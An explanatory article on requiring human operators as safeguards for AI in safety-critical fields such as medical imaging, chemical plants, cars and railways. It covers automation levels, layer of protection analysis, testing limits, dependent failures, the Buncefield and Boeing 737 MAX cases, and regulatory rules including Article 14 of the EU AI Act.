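# Human operators as a safety requirement for AI in safety-critical work

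## What does keeping a human in the loop mean?

A human in the loop is a person who must approve or carry out a machine's action before it takes effect. Lawyers, engineers and journalists also use the phrase loosely, for any rule under which a person must oversee an automated system. Such rules matter most in safety-critical work, such as reading medical scans, running chemical plants, and driving cars and trains, where a failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Many of the people who decide whether to allow artificial intelligence (AI) in this work accept it only if a person approves its actions, watches it or can take over from it. This condition is not universal. The Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's rail regulator, covers passenger trains that run with no staff aboard.

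*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. In aviation, the person had to prevent unintended harm. In autonomous weapons, the person authorised consequential actions. In machine learning, people provided feedback and labels to train the model further. The safety debate draws on the aviation and weapons meanings because labelling data does not stop an accident in progress.

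*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it, so as to reduce the risks sufficiently. Because the activity must be deliberate, a bystander does not qualify, and someone has to assign the role and train a person for it. A person's presence alone is not enough, since Gaube, Langer and colleagues judge the effectiveness of oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm.

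### Approving, monitoring and taking over

In safety-critical work, a "human in the loop" may have any of three jobs, which differ enough that evidence about one may have little bearing on another.

A doctor who reads a scan with AI approves or rejects what the tool finds. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, an AI tool analyses a head CT scan for an acute haemorrhage (sudden bleeding), highlights suspect regions and attaches a probability. A radiologist or emergency clinician then reviews the flags, interprets the images and decides whether to treat. An error can lead to a missed bleed or an unnecessary intervention. The doctor's role as approver depends on the workflow around the tool. Gaube and colleagues note that a fully automated triage system, which sorts patients by urgency, might involve people only minimally. Approval has also spread to office software. Mitchell and colleagues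 describe AI agents, programs that carry out many steps by themselves, which ask the user for permission along the way. This makes the user an overseer too.

A control-room operator's job is to monitor and intervene. Suppose an AI controller at a chemical plant adjusts a reactor's feed and cooling every few seconds, too often for anyone to approve each adjustment. The operator instead watches the temperature and pressure on screens, and can switch the controller to manual or shut the reactor down if the temperature starts to climb. The controller keeps acting unless the operator intervenes, so a problem the operator overlooks continues.

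A driver must take over when partial automation reaches its limits. Suppose a car in slow motorway traffic is steering itself between the lane markings and keeping its distance from the car ahead. It reaches roadworks that have covered the markings, so the feature can no longer hold the lane and the driver has to steer at once. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the American car industry's trade body, describes a traffic jam assistant of this kind in *Levels of Automation* and expects the driver to be ready to take control "with or without warning". Because the warning may never come, this driver also has to monitor the road the whole time. Taking over is a separate job from monitoring only where the system reliably gives warning.

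A person is in the loop, in the strict sense, if the system cannot act without their decision, as when a scan waits for someone to review it. A person is on the loop if the system acts by itself and they can only interrupt it. If the person does nothing, a reactor controller keeps running, and a car keeps driving until it drifts out of its lane or a backup function stops it. Most drivers and control-room operators who supervise automation are on the loop.

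"Out of the loop" has two meanings. It can describe an arrangement in which nobody supervises the system while it runs. Researchers who study how people work with machines also use it for a mental state. Mitchell and colleagues describe an out-of-the-loop performance problem, in which people who have gone from acting to passively receiving information lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening around them. An operator who is officially on the loop can still be out of the loop in this second sense.

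Some oversight happens away from the controls. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which developers might watch for a model's gradual decline over many cases, and from compliance oversight, in which officers enforce rules and contracts. A hospital could use all three for one CT tool. Disputes about human operators mostly concern real-time oversight, where a person has to stop a particular error before it does harm.

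### Levels of automation

Engineers use graded scales to describe how much of a task a system performs and how much it leaves to people. For cars, the usual scale is the six levels defined in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineers' association SAE International. For urban railways, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard *Railway applications* (2025) uses grades of automation (GOA) from GOA1 to GOA4. The rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, reproduces a table from a related standard that adds a GOA0. The driving rows below follow SAE International's chart for the public (2021), and the train rows follow the regulator's table.

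| Level or grade | What the system does | What the design expects of people |
|---|---|---|
| Driving Level 0 | Gives warnings and momentary help | Drive |
| Driving Level 1 | Steers, or else brakes and accelerates | Drive, and supervise the feature constantly |
| Driving Level 2 | Steers, brakes and accelerates | Supervise constantly and step in as needed |
| Driving Level 3 | Drives, under limited conditions | Drive when the system issues a request |
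| Driving Level 4 | Drives, under limited conditions | No takeover while the system is driving |
| Driving Level 5 | Drives, under all conditions | No takeover |
| Train GOA0 | At most controls the points | Drive by sight and keep clear of other trains |
| Train GOA1 | Secures the route and the gap between trains; partly supervises speed | Drive, watch the track, see to doors and emergencies |
| Train GOA2 | Also keeps the speed safe | Answer for driving, the track ahead, doors and emergencies |
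| Train GOA3 | Drives and prevents collisions | See to emergencies, and in some designs the doors |
| Train GOA4 | Runs the whole train | Control-centre staff may handle emergencies |

The role of the person in a car changes most between Level 2 and Level 3. At Level 2, the person is still driving. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE terms, counts anyone who is expected to pay attention as a driver, whatever the car is doing. In Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a law firm's reproduction of the SAE roles, the Level 2 driver must take over the entire driving task immediately whenever the need arises. At Level 3, the same person becomes a "fallback-ready user", who waits for a request to take over. Under the 2016 edition of the standard (SAE International, 2016), a Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds after the request.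 If the user still does not respond, the car may resort to a crude measure such as stopping in its lane. A Level 4 system must be able to bring the car to a safe condition without help.

The railway scale has no close counterpart to the fallback-ready user. A GOA2 driver supervises from the cab, while the attendant on a GOA3 train does no driving, according to Railway News' *What is Automatic Train Operation*. In *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) compared drivers' tasks at GOA1 and GOA2 in Sweden and found that the driver becomes a supervisor at GOA2. Railway News says the system controls speed and braking at GOA2, and gives London's Victoria, Jubilee and Central lines as examples, while the Office of Rail and Road's table assigns acceleration and braking to staff. The two accounts are probably compatible, because a note under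 the table allows technical systems to carry out tasks that staff are responsible for, which would let the system operate the brakes while the driver remains responsible for them.

Even a train with a high grade of automation can have a human in the loop for some decisions. When obstacle detection stops an unattended train on the line, the Office of Rail and Road wants an authorised and competent person to permit the restart, after recording the suspected cause, how staff resolved it and that it is safe to continue.

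Both scales describe designs, not behaviour. SAE International defines a role as what the design expects of a person, whether or not the person does it, so a driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. The level also applies only to the feature that is running, so a driver's duties can change several times in one trip. On railways, Community of Metros' *Research* on unattended train operation found that some metros with GOA4 lines, which need no staff on board, still put attendants on every train for reasons such as customer service. Passengers may prefer this. In a survey of 519 Europeans, Dressler and colleagues found strong acceptance of GOA2 and GOA3 but much less of GOA4, partly because of the absence of staff.

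### Automation bias, complacency and skill fade

A human operator can fail to do what the role requires. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's recommendation, or to miss a problem the system doesn't flag, instead of checking other evidence. For example, a radiologist might accept a false alarm, or overlook a bleed because the tool didn't mark it.

Complacency means monitoring a system less because it has usually been right. A control-room operator who has watched a controller run without faults for a year may check the screens less often.

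Skill fade is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. It would affect an operator who notices a fault promptly but has not run the reactor by hand for years.

### Who can require an operator

The law can require human oversight, as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does for high-risk AI systems. Safety regulators, whose powers are set by law, often leave the choice of safeguard open. In Britain, a railway may run trains without drivers, but it has to make the case for doing so. Any railway planning automation at GOA2 or higher must by law carry out a comprehensive risk assessment, which has to consider how far the driver, an attendant or the system alone fulfils each basic function. The Office of Rail and Road expects a technical system that replaces a person to perform at least as safely.

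Standards bodies have no such power of their own. The foreword to the international version of the SAE levels, in iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, calls use of the document "entirely voluntary". IEC likewise lets each transport authority decide how to apply the railway standard. A standard can become binding when somebody else adopts it. IEC intends its text as a baseline that transport authorities can put into their requests for proposals, and a supplier who wins the contract may then have to meet it.

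Insurers also exert influence through contracts. They can refuse cover, charge more, or make supervision a condition of the policy, though they cannot forbid a company to run a plant unattended. Where the law or a lender requires insurance, refusing cover can come close to a veto. Employers control the operator most directly, through job descriptions, staffing levels and discipline, and they also decide whether the operator has time to do the job. Suppliers of AI products make a weaker demand when they advise users to check the output. Mitchell and colleagues argue that users now bear almost all the responsibility for oversight but mostly lack the means to provide it.

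### What the requirement takes for granted

Requiring a human operator prevents harm only if six conditions hold when the operator is needed. Gaube and colleagues name four: the operator must understand when action is needed and have enough control to take it, the errors must be detectable, and the organisation must allow time. The operator also needs a working skill and some independence from the machine.

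1. The person notices the problem. Something has to be visible or audible, and the person has to be attending to it.
2. The person understands it well enough to choose a response. An operator who sees the reactor temperature rise must work out whether the cooling has failed or the sensor has.
3. The person has time to act before the harm occurs.
4. The person has the authority to act, along with a control that works. An operator who needs a manager's permission to shut down the reactor does not fully have it.
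5. The person has the skill to do the task by hand, under pressure and perhaps after a long spell without practice.
6. The person does not fail for the same reason as the machine. If the controller and the operator both rely on one faulty temperature sensor, both will believe that the reactor is cool.

Mitchell and colleagues write that a human in the loop helps only if that person can "independently see into the loop", which is close to the sixth condition. A doctor can do this by looking at the whole scan instead of relying on the tool's highlights to decide what to examine.

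All six conditions have to hold on the same occasion, so small weaknesses add up. In a hypothetical case where each condition held 95% of the time when the ones before it held, all six would hold only about 74% of the time. Strength in one condition does not make up for a gap in another, so an expert with no time is no better protection than a novice who has plenty. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

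Each job makes different conditions on the list hard to meet. The doctor usually has authority and at least some time, but sees the tool's output while still forming an opinion. The control-room operator's main difficulty is noticing a problem, since hours may pass with nothing to do. The Level 2 driver has full authority over the car, but perhaps only a second or two to use it.

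## Why do safety engineers want a human operator beside an AI system?

Many safety engineers want a human operator beside an AI system because they cannot show that the system is safe enough by itself, so they need another safeguard. They know that operators miss things, and they treat the operator much like a valve or a sensor, which usually works but sometimes fails. Whether this reasoning holds depends on the failure rate they assume for the operator and on whether the operator and the system fail independently.

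### Why a learned system is hard to certify

Engineers certify ordinary safety software by comparing it with a specification, a written statement of what the software must do. The specification for a reactor's shutdown system, for example, might require it to close the feed valve when the temperature passes 180°C. Nobody can write an equally complete rule for recognising a pedestrian, or a haemorrhage on a scan, so developers train a model on examples instead. Reviewers then have no full definition of correct behaviour to check the model against. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a research workshop, lists uncertain surroundings, learned perception and adaptation after deployment among the features that make autonomous systems hard to verify. It concludes that learned components need new forms of specification and verification.

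The car industry has one standard for malfunctions, ISO 26262, and another for missing requirements, ISO 21448. The second covers cars that do what their designers intended but are still dangerous, for instance because a sensor cannot make out an obstacle in certain light. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that ISO 21448 still depends on developers being able to complete the specification well enough before release. One of their counterexamples is a robotaxi that drove into the back of a long articulated bus it was following, because it tracked the front half of the bus and ignored the rear half.

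A learned system may also behave differently when its inputs stop resembling its training data, and engineers have no good way to predict where that will happen. They can load a steel beam past its rating and infer how it will hold up under lighter loads. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why they can't make the same inference about software. Its output can jump after a tiny change in input, and its failures usually come from unobvious combinations of events rather than too much of one identifiable stress. The paper is about conventional programs, but the difficulty is probably at least as great for a neural network that takes in millions of pixels.

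### What failure-free testing can show

Without a specification to check against, a developer can still run the system for a long time and count failures. Suppose dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is then e^(−λn). If the test produces no dangerous failures, the developer can rule out any rate that would have given that result less than a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λn = ln 20, or about 3. So after n hours without a dangerous failure, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n per hour.

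Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10 million per hour therefore takes about 30 million failure-free hours. The book chapter *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* reproduces this figure from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, along with the standard's figure of 46 million hours for 99% confidence. A single system running day and night would need more than 3,400 years to accumulate 30 million hours, and a fleet of 1,000 would need about 3.4 years. If one dangerous failure occurs during that time, the requirement rises to about 47 million hours.

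Littlewood and Strigini cite a stricter limit for airliners of one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours of testing. Even at this limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini also did a Bayesian calculation for an observer who starts with no opinion about the software. After any failure-free period, such as 1,000 hours, that observer should give even odds that the software will run that long again without failing.

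Repairing each fault as it appears does not solve this problem, because the common faults show up first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini analysed one set of test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. In *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) call repairing faults as they appear "fly-fix-fly", and add that it usually relies on the unrealistic assumption that no repair introduces a new fault.

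The rule of three depends on assumptions that are hard to meet with learned systems. Test inputs must occur in the same proportions as in service, and somebody must notice every failure. The program must also start each run from the same state, so one that keeps a memory of earlier runs may not have a constant chance of failing. Updates are a bigger obstacle. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that evidence of reliability expires when the model, its data or its tools change, and that engineers must then retest whatever the change affects. A developer who replaced the whole model every month would need about 41,000 copies running continuously to collect 30 million hours of operation on one version.

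Not every use needs such numbers. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a moderately dependable machine could lower the risk where people doing the work already fail often, as they thought surgeons did in some operations. Modest claims also need far less testing. For a safeguard that acts only when called on, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that it does not work when needed. The table in IEC 61508 requires 30 failure-free demands to support a PFD below 0.1, and 3,000 to support one below 0.001. Engineers therefore replace one very demanding claim about the AI with several modest claims about separate safeguards, and an operator is often already present to serve as one of them.

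### What the AI safety standards cover

International guidance on AI in safety systems is recent and partly unfinished. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually cited as TR 5469, is a technical report, so it describes methods but sets no requirements. It covers AI used within safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. BSI, the British standards body, says a successor is needed because existing general standards do not fully cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes it hard for industries to adopt AI.

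That successor is a series of technical specifications, TS 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, describes Part 1 as requirements for the same three uses, to be read alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 3 will contain worked applications, and ISO/IEC closed the comment period on its draft on 11 April 2026. The car industry already has a framework for AI safety, ISO/PAS 8800. A planned follow-on standard of general requirements, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, was only a preliminary work item in March 2026.

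The scope statements of TR 5469 and TS 22440 do not mention a human operator. The closest they come is the conventional safety function that guards AI-controlled equipment, which normally consists of sensors, logic and valves. An engineer who wants to count a person as a safeguard has to use older methods.

### How an operator earns credit

The chemical industry's usual method is layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which goes through one accident scenario at a time.

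1. The analysts choose an initiating event, such as a controller overfeeding a reactor, and estimate how many times a year it happens.
2. They list the protection layers, the safeguards that could each stop the accident without help from the others.
3. They give each layer a PFD.
4. They multiply the yearly frequency of the event by all the PFDs, which gives the expected frequency of the accident.
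5. They compare the result with a target. If it is too high, they add a layer or improve one.

An automatic trip shuts a process down when a measurement crosses a limit. A fault in the trip can stay hidden until the next test, and on average it will have been there for half the interval between tests. The trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is therefore roughly the yearly rate of hidden faults times half the test interval in years. A trip that develops 0.004 hidden faults a year and is tested annually has a PFD of about 0.002.

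Analysts represent an operator with a human error probability, the chance that a person fails at the task on a given occasion, in place of an equipment failure probability. Chambers (2016) put a question mark after this substitution in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*. Chambers, an engineer at the laboratory of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, asked how anyone could establish that operators remain as reliable as first estimated. A technician can test a trip and replace the faulty part, but an operator's reliability may change between drills with staffing, fatigue or practice.

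An operator counts as a layer of protection only if they can detect the problem, decide what to do and then do it, which Chambers shortens to "detect – think – do". He reports that companies often claimed credit for detection alone. An operator who would certainly see the alarm but has no valve within reach earns no credit in the calculation.

Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, give working rules for the chain. They are process safety consultants who favour using people, who can recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown. Under their rules, the time allowed for the operator to respond should be no more than half the process safety time, which is the time available before the accident. It should also be more than five minutes if the whole response happens in the control room, and more than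 ten if someone has to go out into the plant.

Analysts may use the default probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 for a person without further calculation only if experts agree that the operator has at least 15 minutes to respond, written criteria and instructions exist, one person can carry out the response alone, and the operator can see whether the action worked. Otherwise, they must calculate a figure or collect data from the site. Chambers reaches a similar limit by different reasoning. British guidance counts operator actions as part of the basic process control system, the ordinary equipment and routines that run the plant. The process industry's standard, IEC 61511, allows that system, when claimed as a protection layer, to reduce risk by a factor of less than 10.

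Under the chemical industry's rules, an operator watching a reactor that could run away in three minutes earns no credit. If the same rules applied to roads, the driver of a partly automated car would earn none either, because the driver has only a second or two to take over.

People often want an operator because the AI may do something that nobody foresaw. The rules, however, give the default credit of 0.1 only if the operator has been taught a response that was planned and written down in advance. An operator may well save the plant by improvising, but an analyst has little basis for estimating how likely that is.

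### Independence, and the lesson of Buncefield

Multiplying the layers' probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) is valid only if the layers fail independently. Bridges and colleagues therefore give no credit to an operator whose own mistake started the sequence, since the fatigue, distraction or bad instruction behind the mistake may still be there. They also do not count an alarm as separate from the control system that displays it. In one of their examples, operators cause a low level by failing to switch storage tanks in time. The ordinary level alarm gets no credit because it is part of the cause. The operators have more than an hour to respond to two readings from a separate safety system, and that response could qualify for credit once they practise it every year.

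On 11 December 2005, a petrol tank at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, overflowed while a pipeline was filling it. The vapour exploded and injured more than 40 people. The tank's level gauge had stuck, so the control-room screen showed a level that had stopped rising, and the alarms that depended on the gauge did not sound. Nothing on the screen gave the supervisors a reason to intervene. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but it was not working.

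The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) then had the fuel storage industry assess its tanks using layer of protection analysis (LOPA), and Chambers was in the group that reviewed the studies. In these studies, operators directed fuel to the right tank, monitored the filling and stopped the flow. The same operators also checked levels and responded to alarms, so they could either cause an overflow or prevent one. HSE would not credit an operator as a safeguard if they used the same final valve as another layer of protection, relied on the control system's own sensor and display, or had other demands on their time.

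Chambers lists more ordinary faults in many of the studies: error probabilities copied from unrelated settings, desk analyses by people who did not know how the task was done, and figures not based on any study of the task. He says that tank filling before Buncefield depended on operators for both control and risk reduction. Afterwards the industry kept operators in both roles and added an electromechanical final layer of protection. The tank at Buncefield shows that such a layer also has to be kept working.

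### A worked example

Suppose the AI controller that adjusts a reactor's feed and cooling makes 0.5 dangerous errors a year, and the company will tolerate one resulting accident in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 a year. The safeguards together can then fail on at most 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002 of the errors, or one in 5,000.

If the operator misses 10% of the errors, 0.05 a year reach the automatic trip, which then needs a PFD of 0.0001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.002. If the operator misses half, 0.25 a year reach the trip, and it needs a PFD of 0.0004. Engineers sort such requirements into safety integrity levels (SILs), bands of reliability that a safety function must be shown to reach. SIL 1 covers PFDs from 0.1 down to 0.01, SIL 2 down to 0.001, SIL 3 down to 0.0001 and SIL 4 down to 0.00001.

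| Errors the operator misses | Errors reaching the trip, per year | PFD the trip needs | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.02 | SIL 1 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.002 | SIL 2 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.001 | Limit of SIL 2 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.0004 | SIL 3 |
| 100%, or no operator | 0.5 | 0.0002 | SIL 3 |

If an operator misses half the errors, the company needs the same class of trip as it would with no operator. The operator reduces the equipment needed only after catching at least 80% of errors. Since a SIL 3 trip usually requires duplicated sensors and valves, the catch rate a company assumes affects its costs, which may help to explain the optimistic claims about human reliability that Chambers came across. If an experiment raised the estimated miss rate from 10% to 30%, it would change what the company has to build.

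Making the AI more reliable helps only up to a limit. According to Chambers, IEC 61511 does not let anyone claim a dangerous failure rate below 1 in 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 a year, for an ordinary control system. With an AI controller at that limit and no other safeguard, the accident would happen roughly every 11 years. Other layers of protection would still have to cut its frequency almost 900-fold. A company could claim a lower failure rate only by building and certifying the controller as a safety system, which brings back the testing problem.

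### When safeguards fail together

The worked example assumes that the operator and the trip fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that both rely on one temperature sensor, which reads falsely low on 1% of the occasions when they are needed, so neither acts. On the other 99%, the operator still misses 10% and the trip still fails on 0.2%.

The chance that both fail is now 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.002, or about 0.0102. At 0.5 errors a year, that means an accident about once in 200 years, 50 times as often as the target. Nearly all of the risk comes from the shared sensor, so neither a better trip nor retraining the operator would lower it much. When two safeguards fail from a shared cause, it is called a dependent failure, and analysts who multiply the separate PFDs miss it.

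A human operator and an AI system can fail together, most obviously because they share a sensor, but also because some situations are hard for everybody. Engineers have long tried to make software safer by having separate teams write several versions of it. Littlewood and Strigini found from experiments that this helps, but by much less than it would if the versions failed independently. If one version fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so the others are more likely to fail on it as well.

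The same reasoning applies, by analogy, to a person checking an AI. Suppose an operator catches 90% of problems in drills, but the AI's errors cluster in odd conditions, such as a slowly drifting instrument or an unfamiliar raw material, where the operator catches only half. The calculation should then use a 50% miss rate, and the reactor needs a SIL 3 trip. Using the miss rate from ordinary working days would have led to SIL 2. Using a second AI as the checker could be worse. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, strongly enough that their failure rates can't simply be multiplied.

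The operator's performance may also depend on how good the AI is. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a supervisor's task can get harder as the automation matures and fails less often. Suppose the reactor's AI improves tenfold, from 0.5 to 0.05 errors a year, while the operator's miss rate rises from 10% to 50%. The errors that reach the trip fall from 0.05 to 0.025 a year, which only halves the risk. An analyst who still assumed a 10% miss rate would calculate a tenfold reduction.

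### The driver hidden in a car's safety case

Car makers also count a person as a safeguard, but in a different way. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone (severity), how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm (exposure), and whether the driver can be expected to avoid the harm (controllability). Controllability ratings run from C0, for events that are controllable in general, to C3, for those that are difficult or impossible to control. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) stress in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* that these ratings assume an attentive driver.

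The three ratings together determine an automotive safety integrity level, from A to the strictest, D. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table of levels. For a hazard with the highest severity and exposure, the required level is B if the driver can simply control the event (C1), C if the driver can normally control it (C2), and D if control is difficult or impossible (C3). The requirements for the electronics are therefore less demanding when the driver is better able to control the event.

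Abbaspour and colleagues, who work for the chip maker Qualcomm, analysed the hazard of a hands-free Level 2 driving feature switching on where it should not. They gave the hazard no integrity level because a Level 2 driver stays responsible for the car. Low exposure must also have contributed, since their table assigns level A or B to the same severity and controllability at higher exposures. A separate analysis under ISO 21448 still found a hazard in the feature that needed further work. Abbaspour and colleagues expect some systems to move to stricter levels as automation leaves drivers less able to help.

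A driverless car cannot take safety credit for a human driver's actions, including some that its designers may not know they were relying on. Koopman and colleagues argue that the safety case of a conventional car, the documented argument that it is safe, contains many assumptions about what a competent driver will do after a fault. For example, the driver is expected to press harder on the brake pedal when the power assistance fails, hold the car steady when a tyre bursts, and steer by whatever light there is when the headlights go out. A company that fits a self-driving system to such a car takes over all these duties, and may have to guess what they are if it cannot see the original analysis.

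Koopman and colleagues say the company should obtain the assumptions or infer them from the design, then show that the automation can do what the driver was assumed to do. If it can't get them, it should analyse how each part of the vehicle could fail and treat every defect reported in similar production cars as one that could recur. Koopman and Widen add that designers rely on people for more than handling broken parts. They often rely on human judgment to keep a machine within its limits, as when a pilot decides against flying in extreme weather. Keeping the driver therefore preserves many small safeguards that nobody has listed, which is a better reason for caution than a general faith in human vigilance.

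### The Boeing 737 MAX

Safety engineers can also be wrong to count on a human response when the human is still there. Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high relative to the airflow. MCAS used no machine learning. On each flight, it relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors for that angle.

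Boeing considered the possibility that MCAS would activate without cause. In its safety assessment, it assumed that the pilots would recognise the resulting movement within seconds, counteract it and, if it continued, switch off the electric motor that trims the tail, as a known procedure required. On that assumption, a second sensor did not seem necessary.

In October 2018 a sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 gave a false reading, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed with 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019 after another false reading, killing 157. Detecting, deciding and acting all became harder for the crews. The Lion Air crew had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. The Ethiopian crew switched off the trim motor, but could not turn the trim wheel by hand at that speed, and switched the power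 back on.

The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the assumption in September 2019. Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator that reproduced the nose-down movement but not the sensor failure behind it. In the real flights, the same failure also set off a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude. The failure therefore made it harder for pilots to respond as it required, which an estimate of pilot reliability made separately from the failure would not have revealed.

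The assumption that pilots would handle the fault had some basis. The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the trim motor and landed safely. But a safety assessment can't rely on a response that only some crews manage. When Boeing redesigned MCAS, it made the software compare both sensors and stay off if they disagreed, and it limited how far the function could push the nose down. Boeing also revised the procedures and training, but the new design depends much less on the pilots' response.

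### Automatic monitors as an alternative

Some engineers would go further and put a simple automatic monitor between the AI and the hazard, so that the safety case depends on neither the AI's reliability nor an operator's attention. In a reactor, for example, the AI could have full control below 180°C. Above that temperature, a separate device with its own sensor would cut the feed, whatever the AI was doing. This matches one of the uses in TR 5469, in which conventional safety functions guard AI-controlled equipment.

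A monitor is attractive because, unlike the AI, it can be specified in a sentence, left unchanged when developers retrain the model, and tested every year by technicians. In the reactor example, a trip with a PFD of 0.0002 would meet the target without an operator. So would two independent trips with a PFD of about 0.014 each, which is only SIL 1. By the rule of three, about 210 failure-free demands on each trip would support that figure, but they would not show that the trips fail independently.

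The idea has spread beyond machinery. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an AI agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, and enforcing the agent's limits with permissions and checks it cannot waive. Neogi, Young and Dill (2022) propose a way to judge the in-flight safeguards of autonomous aircraft systems that engineers cannot fully assure at the design stage. They regard flight tests as only a first step in validating the method.

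A monitor works well only if somebody can say in advance what it should measure and how it should respond. A reactor has a temperature limit and a shutdown procedure. There is no comparable limit or procedure for a missed bleed on a scan, because any device that could detect the miss would have to read the scan, and would probably be another learned system. The hands-off feature that Abbaspour and colleagues studied already has this problem. It allows hands-off driving only when its sensors indicate that the road is suitable, and that assessment may itself come from AI, so the researchers ask for diverse sensing as a cross-check.

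The safe action can be just as hard to define. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of the person, and then dragged them as it pulled over. San Francisco's emergency services reported dozens of cases of robotaxis getting in their way. A car that stops to avoid a crash can itself block a fire engine, as Koopman and Widen note, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop at all.

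Shinde and colleagues propose to deal with this by measuring the fallback. They would extend the idea of controllability to driverless vehicles through "transferability", the vehicle's ability to hand over to a backup function that reaches a safe condition in time. The backup would need a demonstrated success rate, with a confidence bound, for each kind of fault and road condition. They expect gaps between design and reality. For example, a plan to pull onto the hard shoulder fails if something is blocking it. The group offers the scheme as a supplement for standards bodies to consider. Three of the six authors work for Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck.

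Monitors are also subject to dependent failure. Two trips that rely on the same sensor are barely better than one. MCAS was a simple function compared with modern AI, yet it brought down two aircraft by acting on false sensor readings. Monitors can also trip falsely, which Bridges and colleagues give as a reason for keeping people who can tell a bad sensor from a real emergency.

For a reactor, a monitor is a better safeguard than an operator. It can provide the required risk reduction, and an operator beside it can deal with false alarms and unanticipated faults without the plant's safety depending on whether they notice in time. The case for a monitor is much weaker for scans and much of driving, where no simple measurement separates safe from unsafe. Designers there often have to choose between a person and a second AI, and the miss rate of whichever they pick directly affects the expected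 number of accidents.

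## What do safety regulators require?

Safety regulators do not always require a human operator. Some rules require people to be present, such as two pilots in an airliner. Others require that someone be able to watch the system, stop it or answer for it, possibly from far away. A third group sets only how safe the result must be and lets the company decide how to achieve it.

| Field | What the rule asks for | What it prescribes |
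|---|---|---|
| Airliners, EU | At least two pilots | Presence |
| Nuclear reactors, US | A licensed operator at the controls | Presence |
| Level 3 motorway driving, UN | A driver in the seat, able to take over | Presence |
| High-risk AI, EU | A design that lets people oversee and stop it | Function |
| Self-moving machines, EU | A way for a remote supervisor to stop them | Function |
| Autonomous ships, UN | A master, not necessarily on board | Function |
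| Scan triage software, US | Clinicians still read every scan | Function |
| Workplaces, Britain | Risks reduced as far as reasonably practicable | Outcome |
| Driverless metros, France | At least as safe overall as existing systems | Outcome |
| Self-driving cars, Britain | At least as safe as careful, competent drivers | Outcome |
| Eye-screening software, US | Accuracy shown in a clinical trial | Outcome |

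### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its human oversight duties only to high-risk systems. These are AI systems for listed uses, such as education and critical infrastructure, and AI that is a certain kind of regulated product or a safety component of one. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official online edition that includes the July 2026 amendments, sets out the oversight rule in five paragraphs.

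Paragraph 1 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The overseer is therefore a safeguard against leftover risk, much like a protection layer in a chemical plant. However, the Act does not require an estimate of how often the overseer fails.

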